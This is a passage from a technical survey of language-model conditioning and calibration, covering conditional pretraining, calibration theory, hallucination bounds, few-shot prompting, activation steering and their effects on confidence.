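*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), which Korbak wrote with seven co-authors, does this from the start of pretraining. The method scores each sentence or line of the training documents with a reward function, and puts a special "good" token in front if the score reaches a threshold and a "bad" token if it doesn't. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" token. By Bayes' rule, a model that predicts the labelled text perfectly gives

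P(x | good) = π₀(x) · P(good | x) / P(good)

With a fixed threshold, P(good | x) is either 1 or 0, so for a single segment this is the conditioning formula with the condition "x scores at least the threshold". Training never maximises a reward. The model also learns from the bad text, which a filter would discard, but under a different label.

In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) reports that this simple method gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining objectives he compared. Using feedback throughout pretraining also tended to work better than saving it for fine-tuning. The method slightly reduced capability, probably because ordinary prompts lack the special tokens and so look unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers introduced the tokens to an already pretrained model, both its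 capabilities and its alignment dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. The label records only what the reward function detects, so a model conditioned on "good" may write violence that the function misses.

Decision transformers apply the same idea to sequences of actions. The training data are records of states, actions and the total reward still to come, and the model learns to predict each action from what precedes it. An operator then enters a high total reward, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it.

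Conditioning on a high total works like choosing the best action only when outcomes don't depend much on luck. Suppose the records contain a safe move that always earns 1 and a gamble that earns 10 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Every record with a total of 10 contains the gamble, so a model conditioned on 10 always picks it, even though it earns only 0.1 on average, compared with 1 for the safe move. In a story, the model would also write the lucky outcome, so the text would be consistent. In a real environment, the model doesn't control the outcome, so the gamble earns nothing 99 times in 100, even though the model correctly predicted what a record with a total of 10 looks like.

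## Why next-word training produces calibrated answers

Steering can only preserve calibration that the base model already has, and it is surprising that base models have any. Training scores their predictions one token at a time and never compares the total probability of all phrasings of an answer with how often that answer is right. No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, and a model could fall short in a way that makes its confidence in answers unreliable. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why this mostly doesn't happen and tested their explanation on dozens of models.

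To measure semantic calibration, the researchers sample 50 responses to each question and define the model's confidence as the share that have the most common meaning. For mathematics problems, a script usually extracts the final answers so the responses can be grouped. For trivia, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, shortens each response to its core answer and judges which answers agree, so "Seattle, WA" is grouped with "Seattle". The tested model is counted as correct on a question if its largest group matches the answer key.

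### Calibration and small reductions in loss

If a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time on all the questions where it has a share of 70%, a simple adjustment would lower the model's loss. Whenever the share is 70%, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every response that gives the top answer by 0.643, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. This lowers the share to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer.

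This is the exponential tilt from the previous section, with a "reward" of τ for responses in the top group and 0 for all others. If c is the confidence and a is the accuracy, the average loss on these questions after the tilt is

L(τ) = log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ + constant

At τ = 0, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this curve is c − a. If the slope is 0.1, a small negative τ lowers the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no value of τ gives a lower loss than τ = 0.

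Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when no rule can lower its loss by adjusting the top answer's probability based only on the model's confidence in that answer. The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping responses, including groupings unrelated to meaning.

Real models are only approximately calibrated, so an approximate version of the result matters more. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) showed that, for yes-or-no predictions, the possible reduction in loss gives both an upper and a lower bound on calibration error. The newer work extends this to many classes. With cross-entropy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the square root of half the possible reduction in loss.

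The square root makes this a demanding condition. In the example, correcting 70% to 60% lowers the loss by only 0.023 per question. A single uncertain token can easily add 0.6, as the "Paris" or "Lyon" token in the first section did even for a perfect predictor. Training therefore removes a calibration error of ten percentage points only if it can achieve quite small reductions in loss.

### Which steps are proved

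Given the theorem, whether a base model is calibrated depends on whether pretraining finds these reductions in loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume, without proof, that it does when they are easy to learn. On this assumption, a base model may be far from the best possible predictor, but no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower its loss. An earlier theorem about neural networks in general comes closest to a proof. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments cannot lower the loss of the best network of a slightly larger size. Real training doesn't find the best network of any size, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

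The other gap concerns which adjustments are easy. "Lower the probability of every answer that means Paris" is a simple instruction about whole responses, but a language model can only change the probabilities of next tokens. The exact rule for each token is

new P(next token) ∝ old P(next token) · (1 + (e^τ − 1)·g)

where g is the probability that the response will end up in the top group if it continues with that token. For example, suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30% of the time, and half of its responses begin with "The", as in "The city was Paris".

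| First token | g | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The probability of "The" stays the same because that opening leaves the answer undecided, and the correction happens later in the sentence. To get these numbers right, the network needs both the overall confidence of 70%, which determines τ, and the value of g for each opening before it writes the first token. Masking leaves out this kind of look-ahead, although here it concerns a short answer that the model may already have determined.

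Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network can compute these look-ahead probabilities, it needs only a small additional circuit to apply the correction. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but they only conjecture that gradient descent would learn it.

A base model should therefore be calibrated on a type of question if it can readily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct, so a researcher can test this condition without an answer key, although measuring calibration requires one.

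### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the style the researchers wanted: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

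Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Calibration was similar whether they replied with a word or a sentence, which fits the idea that it depends on knowing the answer's meaning in advance, not its phrasing. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that calibration improves with size, so the lack of a size effect here may be specific to calibration over meanings.

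Image classifiers have a much more mixed record on calibration, and some are badly overconfident even though developers train them with the same loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy, and often continue training after the loss on unseen images has begun to rise. Developers of language models closely watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises. A proper scoring rule therefore only helps calibration if the model performs well on it outside the training data.

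### Reasoning before answering

With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On a hard problem, it needs this reasoning because it can't predict its final answer at the start. It therefore lacks the early estimates of answer probabilities that the correction requires, so Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that calibration could fail.

On both mathematics sets, the base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but became miscalibrated when they reasoned first, so the difficulty of mathematics didn't cause the miscalibration. When they reasoned first they were underconfident, which is less expected, since most complaints about language models concern overconfidence.

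This happens because of how the method counts answers. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a word problem. Thirty reach the right number, and the other twenty reach many different wrong ones. The right number is the most common answer, so the model gets the question right with a confidence of 0.6. If the same thing happens on every problem, the gap between its accuracy (100%) and its confidence (60%) is 40 percentage points. The pattern on GSM8K was similar. The most common answer was almost always correct, but often led by a small margin.

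Someone who reads only one of those 50 solutions should still be about 60% confident in it, because a single solution is right about 60% of the time. That confidence is too low only for the majority answer.

Training leaves this error in place, although raising the right answer's share from 0.6 to nearly 1 would lower the loss by up to 0.51 per question, more than twenty times the reduction in the earlier example. To correct the error, the network would have to predict from the first lines of a solution which number most of its solutions will reach, and then detect after a slip that this solution is heading for a different one. A model that could do that would hardly need to write out the steps. Whether pretraining removes a calibration error seems to depend more on how easily the network can compute the correction than on how much the correction would reduce the loss.

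### Training on rewards and preferences

The theorem applies to models that minimise cross-entropy or another proper loss. RLHF, DPO and RLVR have other objectives, so Nakkiran and colleagues had no reason to expect models trained with them to be calibrated, although their theory does not rule it out. Many of the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

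Most such models have gone through several kinds of training, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the miscalibration. One comparison separates their effects using the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 and two Zephyr models that other developers built on it, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated when it answered in sentences, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. The theory predicts this because SFT, unlike DPO, keeps the cross-entropy loss.

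The Mistral comparison covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models, and SFT could still harm calibration if its example answers came from a very different distribution. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas in the November 2025 version they blamed instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. The Mistral comparison fits the earlier, narrower wording better, except that DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

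Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), researchers have tried to restore lost calibration by adjusting the temperature, typically using labelled data. But a single temperature can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, so one fitted to GSM8K could make calibration worse on OpenMathInstruct-2.

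### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

The evidence so far matches the theory's predictions but doesn't test its central condition. To test that condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) with a rank of 8. These adapters are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

The researchers sampled each base model 50 times on every GSM8K question and kept only the final answer from each response. They then trained the adapter to produce those answers, whether right or wrong, immediately from the question. In the chain-of-thought case, the adapter had to give the number the model would have reached after reasoning, without writing out the reasoning.

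The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three response styles. On 2,000 questions held out from training, they measured the KL divergence between each model's real distribution of answers and the adapter's prediction. The base models were well calibrated where the adapter predicted their answers well and poorly calibrated where it predicted them badly.

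This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from fifteen points, one model family and one set of questions. The badly predicted cases were mainly the chain-of-thought ones, so much of the correlation repeats a difference that the other experiments had already shown. The smallest model answering in sentences is a more informative case. It didn't reason first, yet its adapter did badly and its calibration was poor, which contradicts a simple rule that base models are calibrated unless they reason.

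### Top answers and familiar questions

The theory covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Suppose a model gives "influenza" 70% and "meningitis" 29% for a set of symptoms, and on such cases influenza is the right diagnosis 70% of the time but meningitis only 2%. The model still counts as calibrated in this sense, even though its probability for meningitis, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to order a lumbar puncture, is more than ten times too high.

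Nakkiran and colleagues explain that their argument doesn't extend to every answer at once because the adjustments would have to depend on the model's entire distribution over answers. There are far too many such adjustments for a model to learn from a realistic amount of text. They expect an intermediate result to hold, but haven't worked out what it is.

Calibration of the top answer also doesn't guarantee the other kinds of calibration described in the first section. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add two more kinds: covering the range of valid responses, and judging when to answer, use a tool or ask for help. They also note that measurements based on grouped samples depend on how researchers define what the model should be predicting.

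The questions also have to resemble the training data. The theory strictly requires a model trained on the same distribution as the test questions, but nobody pretrains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are broad enough for a model to behave as if it had been trained on that distribution. To be calibrated on several sets of questions at once, the model must also be able to tell them apart, which is easy when one is trivia and another is arithmetic.

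TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, violates the assumption because its correct answers systematically differ from what people often write. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test TruthfulQA, but they would expect poor calibration on it.

### Why a calibrated base model makes factual errors

A model whose confidence is accurate can still make false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that under certain conditions a calibrated base model has to make them, even if everything in its training data is true.

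The argument concerns arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. A classical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of items seen exactly once to predict what share of a new sample will be items never seen before. Here it implies that about 200 of the next 1,000 statements from the same source would be about people who are not in the training data.

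A model whose output matches the source must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays that weren't in its training data. It has no information about which of these dates are right. Only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false dates.

For facts that are regular enough, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

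hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small if there are many documents and far more ways to be wrong than right. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without an extra assumption about how probable individual facts are, one error term grows with the training data, and the bound becomes vacuous once the data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

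The bound also does not cover facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. As expected, base models rarely get national capitals wrong. But they often invent academic references, even though most real papers appear on several websites. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these inventions must have another cause, possibly the network's limited capacity, and that a better design might remove them.

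Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the result to prompts and to training data that include "I don't know". They begin with an easier task, which is to tell valid texts from false ones in an even mixture of the two. Any language model can attempt this by calling a text valid if its probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of possible false texts. If V is the number of valid texts, then

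error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when classifying) − V/E − δ

δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real texts above it.

The proof covers the two kinds of classification error in turn. If the model rates a false text above the threshold, it writes that text with a probability of more than 1/E, which is at least double the text's weight in the classification test. If the model rates some real texts below the threshold, calibration requires it to give all the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in reality. The valid texts among these get at most 1/E each, so they get at most V/E in total, and the rest must go to false texts.

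Kalai and colleagues use the same kind of argument as Nakkiran and colleagues to explain why δ should be small after pretraining. Suppose the probability of every text above the threshold is multiplied by s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is δ, up to its sign, so if δ isn't zero, changing s slightly would lower the loss. The pressure to lower the loss therefore makes a base model's confidence accurate, but also pushes the model to write some false statements.

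For arbitrary facts, they again find that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appears only once. For birthdays, if that share is 20%, there are a hundred million examples and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least about 18%. They also describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the share seen once, so the bound can't be raised much.

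A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes a false statement. If one in ten training responses is "I don't know", such a model has a δ of 0.9, and the bound no longer forces any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for all language models as is popularly claimed. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, they add that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated, since it shouldn't hallucinate.

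In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, "calibrated" means that the model makes claims as often as its training text does. A base model asked for the birthday of someone it has never read about might give every date a probability of about 1/365. Its confidence in each date is then accurate, although almost every answer it writes is false. A post-trained model that replies "I don't know" departs from the training text, so it is miscalibrated in this sense, but it hasn't become overconfident about anything. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a truthful model has to misjudge its own accuracy.

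Whether post-training teaches a model to abstain depends partly on how developers grade it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice each and abstain when its two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which would count as a decline on most leaderboards, but its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point was deducted for each error.

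Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the original bound on models small enough to control. They used facts about films to train simple models that predict each item from the one before, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%.

They then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on 10,000 synthetic biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Its miscalibration rose and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, apparently because it put more probability on facts it had learned well. But the same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's language models. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination in those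 models, but only by 8 to 10%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a minimum error rate for calibrated models but doesn't imply that miscalibrated models will do better.

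## Experiments on prompts and activation steering

Prompts and steering vectors leave a model's weights unchanged, so any effect on calibration comes from how the trained network responds to them. A prompt conditions the model exactly, so it should not harm calibration if the model predicts well in that context. In practice, adding a few solved examples to the prompt usually makes a model more accurate, but its confidence doesn't always change to match.

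### Few-shot examples

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA base models up to eight solved examples and used the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the 30-billion-parameter model, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No examples | One example | Eight examples |
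|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topics of news stories) | 37.0%, 0.261 | 83.0%, 0.043 | 85.5%, 0.047 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 60.7%, 0.083 | 93.0%, 0.163 | 96.4%, 0.080 |
| CB (whether a text supports a claim) | 50.0%, 0.069 | 69.6%, 0.312 | 79.6%, 0.181 |
| OpenBookQA (science, with written reasoning) | 38.6%, 0.036 | 56.1%, 0.231 | 66.2%, 0.191 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration tends to worsen with the first examples and then improve. SST-2 fits this pattern, but AGNews doesn't, and on CB and OpenBookQA the ECE after eight examples was still far higher than with none. The low ECE with no examples isn't evidence of a good model, though. Without examples, the model got 39% of the OpenBookQA questions right and was about 39% confident, much like a forecaster who always states the overall average.

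ECE can also rise because a model becomes underconfident. After one SST-2 example, the model was right 93% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163, and the rest must be underconfidence. The example improved the model's accuracy more than it raised its confidence.

Zhang and colleagues found that many wrong answers on the reasoning tasks had high confidence. This is probably because the written reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model states it, so the answer token gets a high probability whether or not the reasoning is sound. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models underconfident after reasoning, but they measured confidence across 50 separate solutions.

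The examples also need to differ from one another. With eight different SST-2 examples, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064. With one example repeated to fill the prompt, accuracy was 61% in the worse of two versions and the ECE was 0.219.

A single example can also bias the model towards particular answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the example's label affected performance. On the MNLI benchmark, the mix of labels that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 predicted was closer to the true mix with no example than with any single example. One labelled example gives almost no evidence of how common each label is, so a good predictor should barely change its estimate of the mix.

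More examples may also help mainly on questions a model can already answer. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that extra examples reduced ECE but not a second measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It suggests that examples make the model more confident even on questions it can't answer.

Recent models have the same problem. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) tested four post-trained models on tasks such as detecting toxic text and answering medical questions. Adding more examples to the prompt typically raised accuracy, but ECE improved only slightly on average and sometimes got worse. Choosing examples similar to the question helped more, reducing average ECE from 0.257 to 0.183 for Phi-4-mini-instruct and from 0.122 to 0.102 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

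The examples contain information that would correct much of the remaining error. The language model assigns probabilities to each example's possible labels before reading the true one, so a program can compare its predictions with the true labels. Dhar and colleagues trained a small separate network to do this and to estimate how likely the model's next answer is to be right. With randomly chosen examples, the network reduced Phi's average ECE from 0.257 to 0.072 on tasks outside the network's training data. Phi had the same record of correct and incorrect predictions in its context, but its own confidence didn't reflect it.

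### Rewording the question

If a model's answers depend on how a question is worded, its confidence under one wording may be a poor guide to whether it knows the answer. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this with paraphrases such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?". They sampled a fixed number of answers per question, either all from one wording or divided among several, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied.

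To compute the spread, they turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and added up the variances of the vector's coordinates. This total splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

The first part comes from random sampling, and the second mostly from sensitivity to the wording.

Cox and colleagues measured the probability that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a right one (the AUROC). Random uncertainty values would score 50%. They call this outcome calibration, but it is narrower than that. It depends only on how the answers rank by uncertainty, so a model could be badly overconfident and still score 100%.

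Researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with twelve answers per question.

| Model and questions | One wording, twelve answers | Six wordings, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Base, Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1% | 73.1% |

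Rewording the prompt raised the chat model's score by four or five points and the base model's hardly at all, but the chat model still scored lower. The chat model's answers also varied more with the wording. On Natural Questions, with two wordings and six answers each, differences between wordings accounted for 32.1% of the total variance for the chat model and 25.5% for the base model. Cox and colleagues estimate that sampling noise alone would account for 16.7%, so the base model was sensitive to wording too.

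They interpret this sensitivity as overfitting to particular wordings, possibly caused by post-training. That seems fair for a chatbot but too strict for a base model, whose predictions should depend on wording because it is evidence about the kind of document being continued. The comparison also involves only one pair of models, and it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of RLHF because the chat version had both.

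Rewording also improved GPT-3.5's score without reducing its accuracy. Raising the temperature improved the score but made the answers less accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template marking the turns of a conversation slightly increases calibration error in instruction-tuned models.

### Computing a steering vector

A vector from one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", also picks up whatever else happens to differ between them. Ostermann and colleagues describe a more robust method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages over many examples. A researcher collects texts that show a trait and texts that don't, records the activations at one layer for each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

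d = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

While the model runs, a program adds m·d to the activation v at that layer. The number m sets the strength of the steering, and a negative m steers away from the trait. Suppose the activations have only two coordinates and average (2, 1) with the trait and (0.5, 1) without it. Then d is the difference between these averages, (1.5, 0), where the second coordinate cancels because it is the same in both.

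### Examples as evidence, vectors as prior belief

Few-shot prompts and steering vectors look like unrelated techniques, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both with one equation. They start from Bayes' rule for a concept c, such as a personality, against its absence c′, given a prompt x:

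log [ P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) ] = log [ P(c) / P(c′) ] + log [ P(x | c) / P(x | c′) ]

The first term on the right is the prior, which is how strongly the model favours the concept before it sees any examples. The second is the evidence in the prompt. Each example in the style of the personality adds evidence, but later examples add less than earlier ones, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as a power of the number of examples, N.

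Steering enters through an assumption about activations. If the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of v, then adding m·d changes them by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change to the prior. Their full equation is

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how evidence accumulates. The log-odds are zero when the concept is as likely as not, and solving for N gives the number of examples at the tipping point:

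N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, let a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence is the square root of N. The table gives the log-odds, with the probability in brackets.

| Examples | No steering | Steering with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 (0.02) | −2 (0.12) |
| 4 | −2 (0.12) | 0 (0.50) |
| 16 | 0 (0.50) | 2 (0.88) |
| 36 | 2 (0.88) | 4 (0.98) |

One unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds, as do the first four examples combined. Together they add 4, which raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.50. Steering also lowers the tipping point from 16 examples to 4. It raises the probability by 10 percentage points when there are no examples and by 38 when there are four, so a mild intervention that looks harmless in a short conversation can change behaviour sharply in a longer one.

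Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Each set represented one personality or outlook: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, or the belief that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions already answered in character, and the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer the next one in character.

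For each model and question set, they fitted the four constants and predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98. Predicted and actual tipping points correlated at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and at 0.91 for Qwen.

This is a very good fit with only four constants, although many of the measured probabilities were close to 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The word "prior" is also an interpretation. In the data, steering adds about the same amount to the log-odds however many examples the prompt contains, and a fixed piece of extra evidence would have the same effect.

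The equation only works for moderate steering. In Llama it held for m between −3 and 3 on the first three sets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of answering in character drifted to 50% even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages over 100 random prompts, so it can be wrong about a particular prompt even when it is accurate overall.

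### Fluency and reliability

Yes-or-no answers are easy to steer because steering only has to change the odds between two tokens. In open-ended text, steering can do more damage. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning and three activation methods on the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. The paper uses "conditioning" for any kind of steering. The aim was to make each model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, in response to general requests such as "Tell a story". A larger language model rated the results.

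Activation steering could get base models to write about the target concept, but their fluency fell sharply when it did. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Of the three activation methods, CAA best balanced including the concept with staying fluent, but prompting and fine-tuning did better on both.

The activation methods barely worked on instruction-tuned models. The text stayed fluent and followed the request, but was mostly indistinguishable from unsteered text. Bigelow and colleagues did succeed in steering instruction-tuned models, and the difference may be due to the target. Choosing between "Yes" and "No" takes one token, whereas a story about carrots requires the model to depart from the request for a hundred tokens. The strength of the steering may also matter, since Macocco and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each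 model and goal.

The ranking reversed when the aim was to remove toxic language. All three activation methods reduced it more than prompting or fine-tuning did, although they again had less effect on instruction-tuned models. Even when the prompt includes an instruction to write politely, the toxic passage that the model is continuing still makes toxic output more likely.

The study also casts doubt on perplexity, a common check for damage that measures how well a second model predicts the steered text. Its correlation with rated fluency was zero, because a sentence repeated ten times is very predictable. The share of distinct words in a text, a much cruder measure, had a correlation of 0.81.

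Steering can also push a model the wrong way, and Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the standard CAA vector does so on many inputs. They used the matrix of second derivatives to examine how quickly a model's behaviour changes when the vector shifts slightly in each direction. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering along the directions of sharpest curvature had the reverse of the intended effect in 53–100% of cases, depending on the condition. The researchers chose these directions for their curvature, so the figures aren't failure rates for ordinary vectors.

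A researcher can partly predict such failures before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the activation difference within each pair of examples with the average difference, which is used as the steering vector. When the individual differences point more closely in the direction of the average, steering has a larger effect and reverses on fewer inputs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that steering also works better when the activations with and without the trait are well separated. If they overlap or point in many directions, one vector can't represent the trait, and we can't assume that the vector adds the same amount to the log-odds for every prompt.

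### Calibration after activation steering

Even a perfectly reliable vector can damage calibration. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as a reward does in the tilt formula. Suppose a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 on a set of medical questions. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds raises that probability to 0.54, but "yes" is still right only 30% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 24 percentage points.

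The same shift would be correct in a clinic where the disease had 2.7 times the usual prior odds. It could also help a model that initially gave "yes" too low a probability. Examples in a prompt can mislead too, if a user invents them to get a certain answer.

Most steering is unrelated to the question the model is answering. Ideally, a vector for cheerfulness would not change the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon", because neither answer is more cheerful. Real vectors may overlap with other concepts, so researchers would have to measure calibration on ordinary questions before and after steering towards such a trait. Such measurements are hard to find. The available studies mostly steer confidence itself or use activations to correct the output probabilities without adding a vector to the network, as *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) does.

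Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, measured calibration directly. They had two small instruction-tuned models answer factual questions and then state their confidence as a number from 0 to 99. To find a direction for overconfidence, they took confident wrong answers and swapped in the right answer, keeping the cases where the swap sharply lowered the stated confidence. The average change in activations gave the direction, which they then subtracted at ten places in the network. These are their results on PopQA, a set of trivia questions:

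| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-3B: ECE | Qwen2.5-3B: Brier score | Llama-3.2-3B: ECE | Llama-3.2-3B: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Both models were so overconfident before steering that almost any reduction in confidence improved calibration, though too large a reduction made it worse again. Llama's ECE was lowest at a steering strength of 0.6, but its Brier score was better at 0.5. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, so the stronger settings may have lowered ECE just by giving nearly every answer the same low confidence.

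In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) show that steering can greatly change a model's stated confidence without any new evidence. They asked each model how confident it was that it could answer a question correctly, without having it answer. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65%. Steering lowered this to 23% or raised it to 99%, while the model's ability to solve the problems stayed the same. Steering vectors from base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions, and one lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 88% to 11%.

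In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for stated confidence was almost at right angles to the direction that predicted how often the model would be right. Adding a fixed vector along the first therefore gives no information about which answers are correct. Miao and Ungar instead measured the model's activity along the second direction for each question and steered the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. They did this in a separate run because steering confidence while a model was solving a problem made its answers less accurate.

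## Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions

Post-training changes a model's weights, so it can alter the model's confidence on every question without any special prompt or steering vector. The simplest way to measure this is to give the same questions to a base model and to the instruction-tuned version its developer released. That version has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both. Researchers nearly always find that tuning makes token probabilities overconfident on multiple-choice exams. They disagree about how tuning affects the confidence a model states, largely because they ask models to rate different answers.

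### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

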